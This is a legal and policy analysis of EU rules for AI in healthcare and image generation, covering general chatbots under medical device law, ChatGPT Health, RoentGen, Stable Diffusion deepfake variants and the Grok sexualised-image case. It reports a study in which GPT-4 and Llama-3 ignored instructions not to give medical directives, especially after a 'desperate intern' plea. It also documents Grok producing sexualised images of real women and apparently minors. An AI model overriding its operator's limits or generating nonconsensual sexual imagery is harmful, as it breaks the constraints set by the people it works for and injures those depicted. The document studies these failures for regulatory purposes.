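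The pending reform would loosen the exemption. Hospitals could transfer in-house tests to other institutions for reasons of patient safety or public health, and would no longer have to show that there is no equivalent test on the market. Allowing transfers would help in an outbreak, when one laboratory may have a working test weeks before any company does. But it would also weaken the reason for the exemption, because the people who made the test would no longer see all of its results.

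A hospital that builds an image generator for its own researchers could have a lighter audit on similar grounds, but the condition about transfer would have to cover the images as well as the tool. A laboratory result is of little use to anyone except the patient and the doctors, whereas a synthetic scan can be emailed outside the hospital and mislead people who don't know where it came from.

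## General-purpose chatbots that answer medical questions

The provider of a general-purpose chatbot, unlike a hospital that makes its own laboratory test, cannot know in advance what the product will be used for or who will read the results. ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products run on large language models, which are networks trained on vast amounts of text, and people ask them about tax, cookery and chest pain. Under the MDR, such a chatbot can give advice that amounts to a diagnosis without being a medical device, as long as its provider does not intend it for a medical purpose.

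### When software is a medical device

The leading case began with a French decree that required special certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. The trade association Snitem and the company Philips France challenged the decree, arguing that some of this software already carried the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU device rules and lets it circulate freely. A French court therefore had to decide whether prescription software was a device.

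The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), usually called Snitem, held that software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a specifically medical purpose. Use in a medical context is not enough. Software that checks a patient's own data against a proposed drug and warns of interactions or excessive doses is a device, even though it never touches the body, but software that only stores patient records or repeats the warnings in a drug's instructions is not. The Court was interpreting the old directive, but the preamble to the MDR also excludes general-purpose software, even when people use it in healthcare.

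This exclusion makes sense for a spreadsheet. If a nurse uses one to calculate doses, nobody expects the software company to run a clinical investigation. A chatbot is as versatile as a spreadsheet, but it supplies the medical knowledge that the nurse would have to put into a spreadsheet. The legal test does not account for this difference.

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), revised in June 2025, sets out the law as a series of steps. Software is a device in its own right only if it does more than store, transmit or simply search for data, acts for the benefit of individual patients, and has a medical purpose. The requirement to benefit individual patients excludes medical atlases and generic treatment pathways. Under the revised text, a search that uses natural-language processing is not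 a "simple search" if it contributes to a medical purpose.

A chatbot that answers a question about the user's own rash passes the first two steps because it composes a new answer for one person. Whether it is a device then depends on its purpose. Under the guidance, the risk of harm is not a criterion for that decision. A chatbot whose mistakes could kill is therefore outside the MDR if it has no medical purpose. Risk affects only which class is assigned to software that already qualifies as a device.

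### What counts as evidence of purpose

Disclaimers, instructions and advertising are all evidence of a product's purpose. If a chatbot's terms of use include "not medical advice" but its advertisement shows someone asking it about a lump, an authority can consider both. The law firm Simmons & Simmons notes in *Software under the medical devices regulations* that the MDR's rules on claims extend to advertising, and that a manufacturer must support any medical claim with clinical evidence or stop making it.

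Software can fall outside device law because of how its purpose is worded, so companies have a reason to say little about what their software is for. Some product names still claim a medical role. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* counted more than 1,000 health-related versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's public store, where users can publish customised chatbots. Over half had a health professional's title in their name or description. Someone who publishes a chatbot as a "cardiologist" would find it hard to deny that it has a medical purpose. The ten most popular accounted for over 300,000 of about 360,000 conversations, so an authority could cover most of the use by examining those ten.

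The market research company EMARKETER describes a study in which the share of AI responses to medical queries that carried a disclaimer fell from 26 per cent in 2022 to 1 per cent in 2025. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the fall does not mean that chatbots stopped recommending doctors.

It is unclear whether an answer written for one user counts as the manufacturer's statement about what its product is for. If it does, a single unexpected reply could turn a general chatbot into a medical device. If not, a provider can rely on a disclaimer that hardly anyone reads while its product routinely gives diagnoses. Authorities could reasonably ignore isolated answers but count a regular pattern that the provider knows about.

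### Testing whether chatbots stay within their instructions

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether written instructions could keep a general model from acting like a medical device. They applied US rather than EU criteria to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, software is a device if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

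The researchers told each model that it was supporting a doctor's office without FDA authorisation and must not replace or direct the doctor's judgment. They then asked for advice on preventive care, and next on an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose). Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, so every percentage below is based on 25 answers. In a second round, they gave the models 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to show which kinds of support need authorisation.

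| Request | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, instructions only | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

*Share of final answers that gave device-like advice*

The examples did not change the overall rate in emergencies. The instructions were also stronger than an ordinary disclaimer, which warns the user but does not instruct the model. A company that intends its chatbot only for general information therefore cannot assume that a disclaimer, or even an instruction to the model, will limit the chatbot to that purpose.

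A high rate is not necessarily bad for patients. A chatbot that followed its instructions by refusing to mention naloxone, the antidote to opioids, during an overdose might let someone die. But in Weissman and colleagues' own table, Llama-3 recommends aspirin for a stroke, a severe allergic reaction and an opioid overdose. Aspirin does nothing for an overdose and can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, so it is hard to accept their judgment that all the recommendations were clinically appropriate.

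The rates might be higher by EU standards, because preventive advice about a particular patient could also count as information for a medical decision, provided the software had a medical purpose. However, both models are now old, and the experiment does not show how often newer ones would cross the same line.

Tests from 2026 have focused more on the quality of the advice. In *Assessing the clinical applicability of large language models for microwave ablation guidance*, Sedaghat, Kauczor and colleagues asked general models about a procedure that destroys tumours with heat. They found that all the models had strong potential as advisers and that ChatGPT scored highest, but scores varied between models and between raters. They still called for careful oversight, especially for advice about a particular patient.

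Digital Health Insights reports research in which models were good at identifying conditions and suggesting the next step, but people struggled to understand the chatbots' answers. An audit that gives a model complete case descriptions could therefore miss the errors that arise when a patient using a chatbot alone leaves out a symptom or misreads the reply.

### The launch of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI announced a separate health section of its chatbot, where users can connect medical records and data from fitness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. It describes the section as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and says it is meant to help users understand test results, prepare for appointments and follow patterns over time. The company also says doctors helped shape how urgently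 the chatbot tells people to seek care.

This disclaimer might not keep the product outside the MDR. The legal list of medical purposes also includes the prevention, monitoring and prediction of disease, which OpenAI does not rule out. One of its sample questions is "How's my cholesterol trending?", and an answer based on the user's own blood tests comes close to monitoring. OpenAI could reply that it only explains existing laboratory results in plain language, but that defence is weaker because the product also draws on the rest of the user's medical record.

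EU authorities have not had to decide whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device because OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of the launch. Pye (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* that OpenAI confirmed access there must wait for further compliance work. OpenAI opened the service to US users in July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). A Ukrainian news report from the same month, InternetUA's *ChatGPT навчився працювати з медичними даними, але функція доступна не всім* (2026), attributes the continued absence from Europe to strict rules on health data, so device law may be only part of the reason or may not be a reason at all.

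Europeans can still paste blood test results into ordinary ChatGPT and ask what they mean. They get medical advice without the connection to their medical records or the extra privacy protections. If device rules did keep the health section out of Europe, they discouraged the product with a visible medical use without restricting the general one.

Regulators have mostly worked on future rules. The EU's pending rewrite of Rule 11 concerns which class medical software belongs in, so it does not decide whether a general chatbot is a device. The UK government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The British device regulator, the MHRA, has invited companies to join a test programme on monitoring AI devices after sale. RAPS's *FDA,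 MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British officials are discussing rules better suited to generative products.

The patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked chatbot misuse first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. ECRI noted that general chatbots are neither designed nor regulated for healthcare.

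### What should bring a chatbot under device law

Some researchers want regulators to judge a chatbot by what it does, whatever its provider calls it. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, argue this for chatbots that behave like therapists, citing documented harms, including suicides. Martin and Peile (2026), a student fellow and a law student at Harvard, argue under US law that people actually use ChatGPT Health to get diagnoses from symptoms, and that the FDA should have to intervene.

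In *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, Gilbert, Freyer and colleagues (2025) want authorities to remove clearly unsafe health chatbots under the present rules, and to adapt the rules for others so that patients can benefit from their conversational abilities. Gilbert has consulted for Ada Health and holds share options in it. Ada sells a symptom-checking app, so it could gain if general chatbots faced the same requirements.

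The strongest evidence for this approach is OpenAI's own count of 230 million people a week asking about health. With that many, the company cannot plausibly treat medical use as an accident. The MDR already requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only if their product is a device, so a provider that avoids device status also avoids this duty.

A test based on every foreseeable use would cover too much, including search engines, which people also use to diagnose themselves. If a chatbot's purpose included every question users might ask, it would include questions about heart attacks, and the strictest-rule principle would probably put the whole product in class III. Its provider would then need clinical evidence for almost every disease.

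Current models would have difficulty meeting such requirements. *A future role for health applications of large language models* names variable output, poor explainability and invented statements as obstacles to approval. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* adds that EU and UK rules require changes to a product to be controlled, and concludes that existing models probably do not comply. Providers might respond by blocking all health questions, which would hurt people who cannot easily see a doctor.

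Keeping the manufacturer's stated purpose as the trigger avoids this problem. A company knows before launch which claims it must prove, and a notified body knows what to test. The drawback is that a provider can profit from medical use while disclaiming it. Authorities could limit this without new legislation by giving advertisements, product names and sample questions more weight than a sentence in the terms of use.

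A third approach is to regulate only the medical application built on a general model. Snitem supports this because the Court held that when software combines medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones need the CE mark. Under the guidance, the manufacturer must define each module's boundaries. This approach would work well for ChatGPT Health, which has its own memory and keeps its files separate from other chats. It would not cover ordinary chats, where a user can ask for a recipe and then ask about a rash in the same conversation.

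The maker of a separate medical app would also depend on a model that another company can change. *Doctor Chatbot*, a legal analysis, warns that the AI Act and the MDR together may leave some risks of generative medical systems unregulated. Weissman and colleagues suggest an authorisation for general medical advice, or one that assesses the company instead of each product, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to test a system with such broad uses.

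Regulating the application is the best starting point because it gives an assessor a defined product to examine. Regulators should also place a duty on providers of general chatbots who know that many people rely on them for a particular kind of medical help, such as therapy. The duty could cover only that function and require tests of long conversations and a way to report harm.

### How off-label use differs

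Doctors also use ordinary devices off-label, meaning for purposes the manufacturer never stated. For example, a surgeon may put a stent made for bile ducts into a leg artery. Device law tolerates this partly because the surgeon takes professional responsibility for the choice. The surgeon also knows the patient's history and can check whether the artery stays open. If the stent fails, the hospital can report the incident to the manufacturer, which has its own reporting duties. The MDR also requires manufacturers to look for systematic off-label use in their clinical follow-up and check whether the stated purpose is still correct.

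The first two safeguards still apply when a doctor consults a general chatbot about a patient, because the doctor remains responsible for the treatment and can compare the answer with an examination. But device law does not require the chatbot's provider to report serious incidents, because the chatbot is not a device.

A member of the public who uses the same chatbot alone has none of these protections. No clinician checks whether the advice suits them, and even a provider that holds their medical records does not examine them or follow up the next day. As with an app that misses a melanoma, users may never trace the harm to the chatbot, so it may become known only through the press or the courts. InternetUA reports that the July launch coincided with a lawsuit by an American who said that ChatGPT's health advice had nearly ended in tragedy.

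The provider of an image generator can likewise call it a general creative tool, so its audit tier should also depend on how the provider advertises it and what the provider knows about its use. A use the provider did not plan for should get a lighter audit only if an identifiable professional is responsible for the image, knows whom it could harm and has somewhere to report a failure.

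## Stable Diffusion: one set of weights in radiology research and in deepfake tools

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, is a model that people can download and run on their own computers. Its publisher therefore cannot count how many people use it for a given purpose, as a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can count the people who ask about their health. Within months of the release, researchers had retrained the model to produce chest X-rays. By the end of 2024, other people had made hundreds of versions of it that each produce pictures of a particular real woman.

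### From captions to chest X-rays

Stable Diffusion has three main parts. A text encoder turns the user's description into numbers. A second network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those numbers. A decoder then turns the result into a picture. To train the second network, developers add noise to a real picture, have the network predict the noise, and adjust its weights to reduce the error.

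The developers had trained Stable Diffusion on captioned pictures from the internet, so it had learned little about radiology. In *RoentGen*, Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) trained it further on X-rays from a Boston hospital and radiologists' summaries of them. Their main training set had about 38,000 frontal images, and the longest training runs took a day on a cluster of specialised chips. Most of the team worked at Stanford, but two members were affiliated with Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, so the company had at least some knowledge of this use.

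The researchers then generated X-rays from the summaries of patients whose images they had held back. They measured how much the synthetic images differed statistically from real ones, whether an existing diagnostic program found the right conditions in them, and whether a report-writing program described them correctly.

| Test | Original Stable Diffusion | Retrained on a few examples | Retrained for a day | Real X-rays |
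|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical distance from real X-rays (lower is better) | 47.7 | 19.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Diagnostic program's score, average of five conditions (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Factual agreement of the automatic reports (higher is better) | – | 9.0 | 18.9 | 22.5 |

A version trained for only 20 minutes scored 0.84 on the diagnostic test, higher than the real X-rays. When the researchers looked at the pictures, they preferred those from the longer training. They suspected that the briefly trained version made every abnormality obvious, and so easier for the program to detect. A high score on this test can therefore mean that the pictures are less realistic.

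The practical aim was to make training data, because labelled medical images are scarce. A diagnostic classifier improved by 5 per cent when the team added synthetic X-rays to the real training images, and by 3 per cent when they used a larger, entirely synthetic set. The gains were modest, and the generator was trained on images from a single hospital.

Specialised models soon did better. *Vision-Language Generative Model for View-Specific Chest X-ray Generation* (2023) describes one that clearly outperformed a retrained Stable Diffusion. The paper's main explanation is that X-rays look little like ordinary pictures and radiology reports are longer than captions.

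### Invented detail

A radiologist's summary may mention only a little fluid beside the left lung, so the generator has to make up the ribs, the heart and everything else. This matters little if the picture is one of thousands in a training set and the anatomy is plausible, but in early work the anatomy was often implausible. Chambon and colleagues cite a model that generates three-dimensional scans. Radiologists checked 50 of its scans and found major anatomical inconsistencies in up to 32 per cent of them.

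*A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) presents ChexGen, a generator of synthetic chest X-rays that can also work from annotations. Its developers used it to add to training sets, to prepare diagnostic models that had few real examples to learn from, and to assess whether models work equally well for different groups of patients. The last use is the most sensitive to invented detail. If ChexGen misrepresents how a disease looks in older women, for example, a diagnostic model could pass the fairness test and still miss the disease in real patients. ChexGen's images are also only 512 pixels wide, a much lower resolution than an ordinary hospital X-ray, so small findings may disappear.

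### When the radiology tool is a device

Under EU law, a medical device must have a medical purpose that benefits individual patients. RoentGen does not meet this definition if researchers use it only to make data, because no doctor relies on the images to treat anyone. A version that made practice X-rays for medical students would be excluded for the same reason.

If a company sold radiologists a tool that generated a missing side view from a patient's frontal X-ray, the tool would be a medical device because it would provide information for a diagnosis. Under Rule 11, it would be in at least class IIa. That class would probably be right if the radiologist used the tool to help look for ordinary pneumonia. If it helped to find a collapsed lung in an emergency, it would be in class IIb, or in class III if doctors acted directly on the generated view. Such a tool would be hard to justify in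 any class, since the side view would contain no information about the patient beyond what was already in the frontal X-ray or the radiologist's notes.

A diagnostic program whose manufacturer trained it on synthetic X-rays falls between these cases. The program is the device, and its notified body can ask how the manufacturer made the training data. Updates complicate this. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital where one program's risk score feeds several others. A routine update to the first can push the others outside the range their makers tested, even though nobody has changed them. A manufacturer that keeps generating training data with a changing model has a similar problem, so it should at least record which version made each image.

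### The deepfake variants

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute published the fullest count of abusive versions in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They examined the descriptions, labels and download figures of models shared on two popular websites, but for ethical reasons generated no pictures.

Researchers collected all 34,439 model variants on one site that their makers had marked as depicting a celebrity. These variants were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, and they came from several base models, not just Stable Diffusion. Of the hundred most downloaded, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Most of the women were actors, musicians, pornographic performers or internet personalities, but one variant depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

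The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer family of downloadable models. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women. These variants made up 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion sample and 29 per cent of the Flux sample. Most of the Stable Diffusion variants in the sample were therefore not deepfake tools, which matters for any rule that would treat the base model as a deepfake tool.

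Finally, the researchers compared the variants with the sites' rules. Both sites restricted sexual depictions of real people, but one applied its rule mainly to the sample pictures, so a variant could stay online if those were decent, whatever users made with it. The other site prohibited content about people who had not consented, but the researchers found almost 200 such variants there and no mention of consent in any of them.

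The figures do not measure how many sexual pictures people made, because one person may download dozens of variants and one variant can produce any number of pictures. Some makers openly signalled a sexual purpose, but others may have wanted only portraits. The count also leaves out everything people made and shared privately, so Hawkins and colleagues are probably right that the full problem is larger. Hawkins then worked at Google DeepMind, whose image generators compete with downloadable ones, but the counts come from public records.

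### Who is responsible after a modification

Device law generally holds whoever last set the product's purpose responsible. Under Article 16 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a company takes over the manufacturer's duties if it sells a device under its own name, changes the intended purpose, or modifies the device in a way that may affect its compliance. A company selling under its own name is exempt if it agrees with the original manufacturer to name that manufacturer on the label. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the new manufacturer must register and apply for its own conformity assessment.

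Article 16 applies only to products that are already devices, and Stable Diffusion was never one. A company that turns it into a radiology tool is the manufacturer of a new device. The company is responsible for the whole tool, including the parts it downloaded, as it would be if Article 16 applied.

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways to become the provider: putting one's name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. In a paper from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, Schnurr points out that the third way requires no technical change, and warns against a threshold so low that it would turn many ordinary users of general systems into providers.

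Neither article covers the person who makes a deepfake variant, because the variant has no medical purpose and making pictures of a celebrity is not on the high-risk list. That person can retrain the weights completely without taking on any of the duties that a radiology company would have. The AI Act's separate ban on sexual deepfakes has to cover these cases instead.

### The compute thresholds

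The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which image models fall under the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. A model usually qualifies if it can turn text into images and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A model that does only one narrow task is excluded even if it meets both conditions, so a generator that makes only chest X-rays would probably not qualify.

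Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the total chip time in seconds by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed they achieved. The model card for the first version of Stable Diffusion, in a copy on Hugging Face, lists 150,000 hours on a common type of chip. At the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes for that type, this comes to about 8 × 10²² FLOP.

| Model or threshold | Training computation (FLOP) |
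|---|---|
| Presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| General-purpose model | 10²³ |
| Stable Diffusion, first version | about 8 × 10²² |
| One third of that amount | about 2.7 × 10²² |
| RoentGen's longest retraining | at most about 8 × 10²⁰ |

The first version of Stable Diffusion is therefore just below the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30 per cent margin of error, so the model could fall on either side, and a model below the threshold can still count if it is exceptionally versatile. Later versions took far more compute to train and are very probably above the threshold.

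Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. RoentGen's retraining used about 1 per cent of the original's computation. A deepfake variant takes far less, because its maker usually trains only a small set of extra weights on a home computer. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the threshold forward-looking. The amount of computation is a reasonable sign of how much a model's general abilities have changed, but it gives almost no indication of whether someone has given the model a harmful purpose.

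Crossing the 10²³ threshold would not bring much scrutiny of harm either. Providers must document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those that release the model under a free and open-source licence, without charging for it in any form, are exempt from the documentation. Only models with systemic risk need a risk assessment, and a model is presumed to have systemic risk when its training uses more than a hundred times that much computation.

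The line does matter to a company that builds a high-risk tool, because Article 25 requires the company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A radiology company could therefore ask the publisher of a later version of Stable Diffusion for such an agreement, but perhaps not the publisher of the first version.

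### Where the device model works

The device model suits the radiology tool well. The manufacturer states what the tool is for and who may use it, a notified body can test it on that task, and hospitals can report failures. The notified body does not have to certify Stable Diffusion itself, just as it does not certify silicone for every use before a company puts it in an implant. Downloadable weights are an advantage here because the manufacturer can keep a fixed copy, whereas an app built on a hosted chatbot may change when another company updates the model.

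The same method does not give the base model a single class. As with any general image generator, the class depends on whether a model with no list of uses is treated as having no critical use or as having every use. A class would also be hard to enforce, because existing copies would still work after an authority withdrew the certificate.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) concludes that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation. The features their applications share are mostly technical, such as size and computation, which are easy to measure but give regulators little information about harm. The paper recommends regulating uses and effects, and considering the whole chain of people and companies that could prevent a harm. This fits Stable Diffusion, where a rule based on computation treats an X-ray generator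 and a deepfake variant alike.

### The publisher's duties

Open-source developers have a strong case against holding publishers responsible for variants they can neither see nor prevent. Large companies that keep their models on their own servers can afford monitoring and lawyers, but a university group might stop publishing its models. Research such as RoentGen would then depend on what those companies allowed.

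Some campaigners against deepfakes accept much of this. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) wrote *Addition to the AI Act* for AlgorithmWatch, a human-rights organisation that supported the ban on sexual deepfakes. They argue that anyone who builds on a model and removes its safeguards should be liable, not the model's provider. But they also demand that providers put reasonable safeguards in the model itself, with regular testing.

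RoentGen complicates the rule about removing safeguards. Chambon and colleagues switched off Stable Diffusion's built-in filter because it kept raising false alarms over medical prompts. The maker of a deepfake tool would also switch it off, but their reason was harmless and no real person's likeness was at stake. Liability should therefore depend on what the modified system is for and what it can foreseeably produce, not on the removal alone.

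The best reply to the developers is that only the publisher can make some decisions. It chooses the training pictures and decides whether to release the weights, and after 2025 it can hardly claim to be surprised by deepfake variants. Those decisions may affect how much abuse follows. Uploads of deepfake variants rose sharply in August 2024, when Flux was released. Flux produced better pictures and was easier to customise. The timing does not prove that Flux caused the rise, but by December, 44 per cent of the new Flux variants of the most common type on one site depicted identifiable people.

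A publisher could leave sexual pictures out of the training data, but Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that users can retrain the model to produce them. It makes sense to require checks that a publisher can do before release, such as screening the training data and testing the weights without filters, and to drop duties that assume it can monitor or recall copies. A small research group could manage a short list of such checks if the regulator supplied the tests.

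The websites that host variants are better placed to act afterwards, because they can see and delete each upload. About 2,800 accounts had uploaded the 34,439 variants, and one account had uploaded 975, so closing a few accounts could remove many variants. One of the sites reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models meant for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no variants there designed to produce realistic pictures of children. People could still trade variants privately, but far fewer people would come across them.

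## Grok's sexualised images and the EU ban that followed

Unlike the publisher of Stable Diffusion, which cannot see what people make with its weights, the company xAI could see what people made with its chatbot Grok. It trained Grok, ran it on its own servers and owned X, the social network where Grok posted its pictures. Around the turn of 2026, users still got Grok to publish millions of sexualised images in less than two weeks, many of them altered photographs of real women. The EU opened an investigation under its law on online platforms. It then banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual deepfakes without adequate safeguards, even if their providers never intended such use.

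### Millions of images in nine days

Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk, who controls xAI, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests to undress other people rose sharply. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's post.

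Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The newspaper used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, classified a random sample with the help of AI and scaled up the result. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the research organisation AI Forensics, gives the third estimate.

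| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 | About 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | People in minimal attire |
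| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | None |

These results are closer than they look. The Center's count included men, children and people in ordinary swimwear. In Bouchaud's data, 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so women in minimal attire made up very roughly 43 per cent of the images, close to the newspaper's 41 per cent.

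Sampling error hardly affects the Center's main figure, since a random sample of 20,000 is accurate to within about one percentage point. It matters more for the estimate of sexualised images of children. The Center found 101 such images in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone would allow anything from about 19,000 to 28,000, and both people and AI models can misjudge someone's age. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2 per cent of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That share is higher than the Center's, but it includes 18-year-olds and non-sexual images, and the ages were estimated by Google's Gemini model.

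*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports the Center's estimate as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. This is too strong, because the figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and an image the Center calls sexualised is not necessarily illegal.

None of the groups measured whether the people shown had consented. Some of the images may show invented people or the users themselves, although the newspaper found that many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. The counts also leave out anything made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

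Even the lowest estimate is very large. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for fake sexual material, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, though totals for videos and pictures are not strictly comparable. Visitors had to seek out that forum, whereas Grok's pictures appeared on a mainstream social network, where the women they showed sometimes saw them. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under hers.

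### What X changed

On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to users who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week X announced that nobody could ask the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". According to Conger and colleagues, Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

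Neither restriction applied to Grok's own app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on 15 January, the day after X announced the second restriction.

X reduced the abuse within days by limiting who could use the function and which requests the account accepted. It could presumably have imposed the same limits before the function became popular.

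### Risk duties for very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Under Article 34, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before launching a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They also include gender-based violence, so platforms have to consider some material that is legal to post.

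Article 35 requires a platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. The platform might redesign a function, restrict who can use it or test it further.

Article 37 also requires a yearly audit, in which an independent organisation checks whether the platform has met its duties under the DSA, including those on risk. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, much as a device manufacturer chooses its notified body, and must give the auditor access to data and premises. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or explain why it will not.

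The DSA therefore already ties audits to a deployment setting, which it identifies by the number of users. That number is harder to manipulate than intended purpose, which a company can change by rewording its instructions. But it is a crude measure, because a small website that digitally undresses people in photographs faces no such audit.

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal case (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service, and whether X prepared a special risk report before deploying them and sent it to the Commission, as the Commission says Article 42(2) requires. On the same day the Commission extended a December 2023 investigation into how X recommends posts. Britain, India, Malaysia and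 the United States had already begun inquiries under their own laws.

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned or assessed Grok. X offers Grok in three variants, and she argues from the companies' legal and technical links that each is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. She also found that X treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

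An auditor under Article 37 can object to an incomplete assessment, but the weakness is still serious because the platform writes the first description of its own service and every reviewer starts from it. A device manufacturer has less freedom to leave things out, because a notified body certifies named products and the manufacturer cannot lawfully sell a class IIa product that is missing from the certificate.

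The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act make the scope of these reports more important. When an AI system is embedded in a very large platform, the DSA's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit are now the "first point of entry" for assessing it. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. However, authorities can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so documents that X hands over in the DSA case would not automatically be available in a case under the AI Act.

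The Grok case was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. The remedies that the Commission accepted from X in July addressed earlier infringements, for which X was fined €120 million in late 2025, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Vergnolle reports that the US administration is pressing the EU to enforce the DSA less strictly. She considers Grok the easiest kind of case, because nobody seriously defends child sexual abuse material, and doubts that the Commission can succeed with disinformation or addictive design if it fails here.

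### Two ways for a provider to break the ban

Members of the European Parliament called for a ban within two weeks of Musk's post. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) reports that the Commission was then only "looking into the matter". Legislators added the ban to a bill already under way to simplify the AI Act. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the bill through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes.

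The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and consists of two additions to Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The first covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The second covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive.

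A provider can break the rule in two ways. The simpler is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material, such as an app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs. In this case the ban, like medical device law, depends on the system's intended purpose.

The second situation does not depend on purpose. A provider is also liable if all of the following are true:

- The system's design, training, abilities or user functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
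- Users can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
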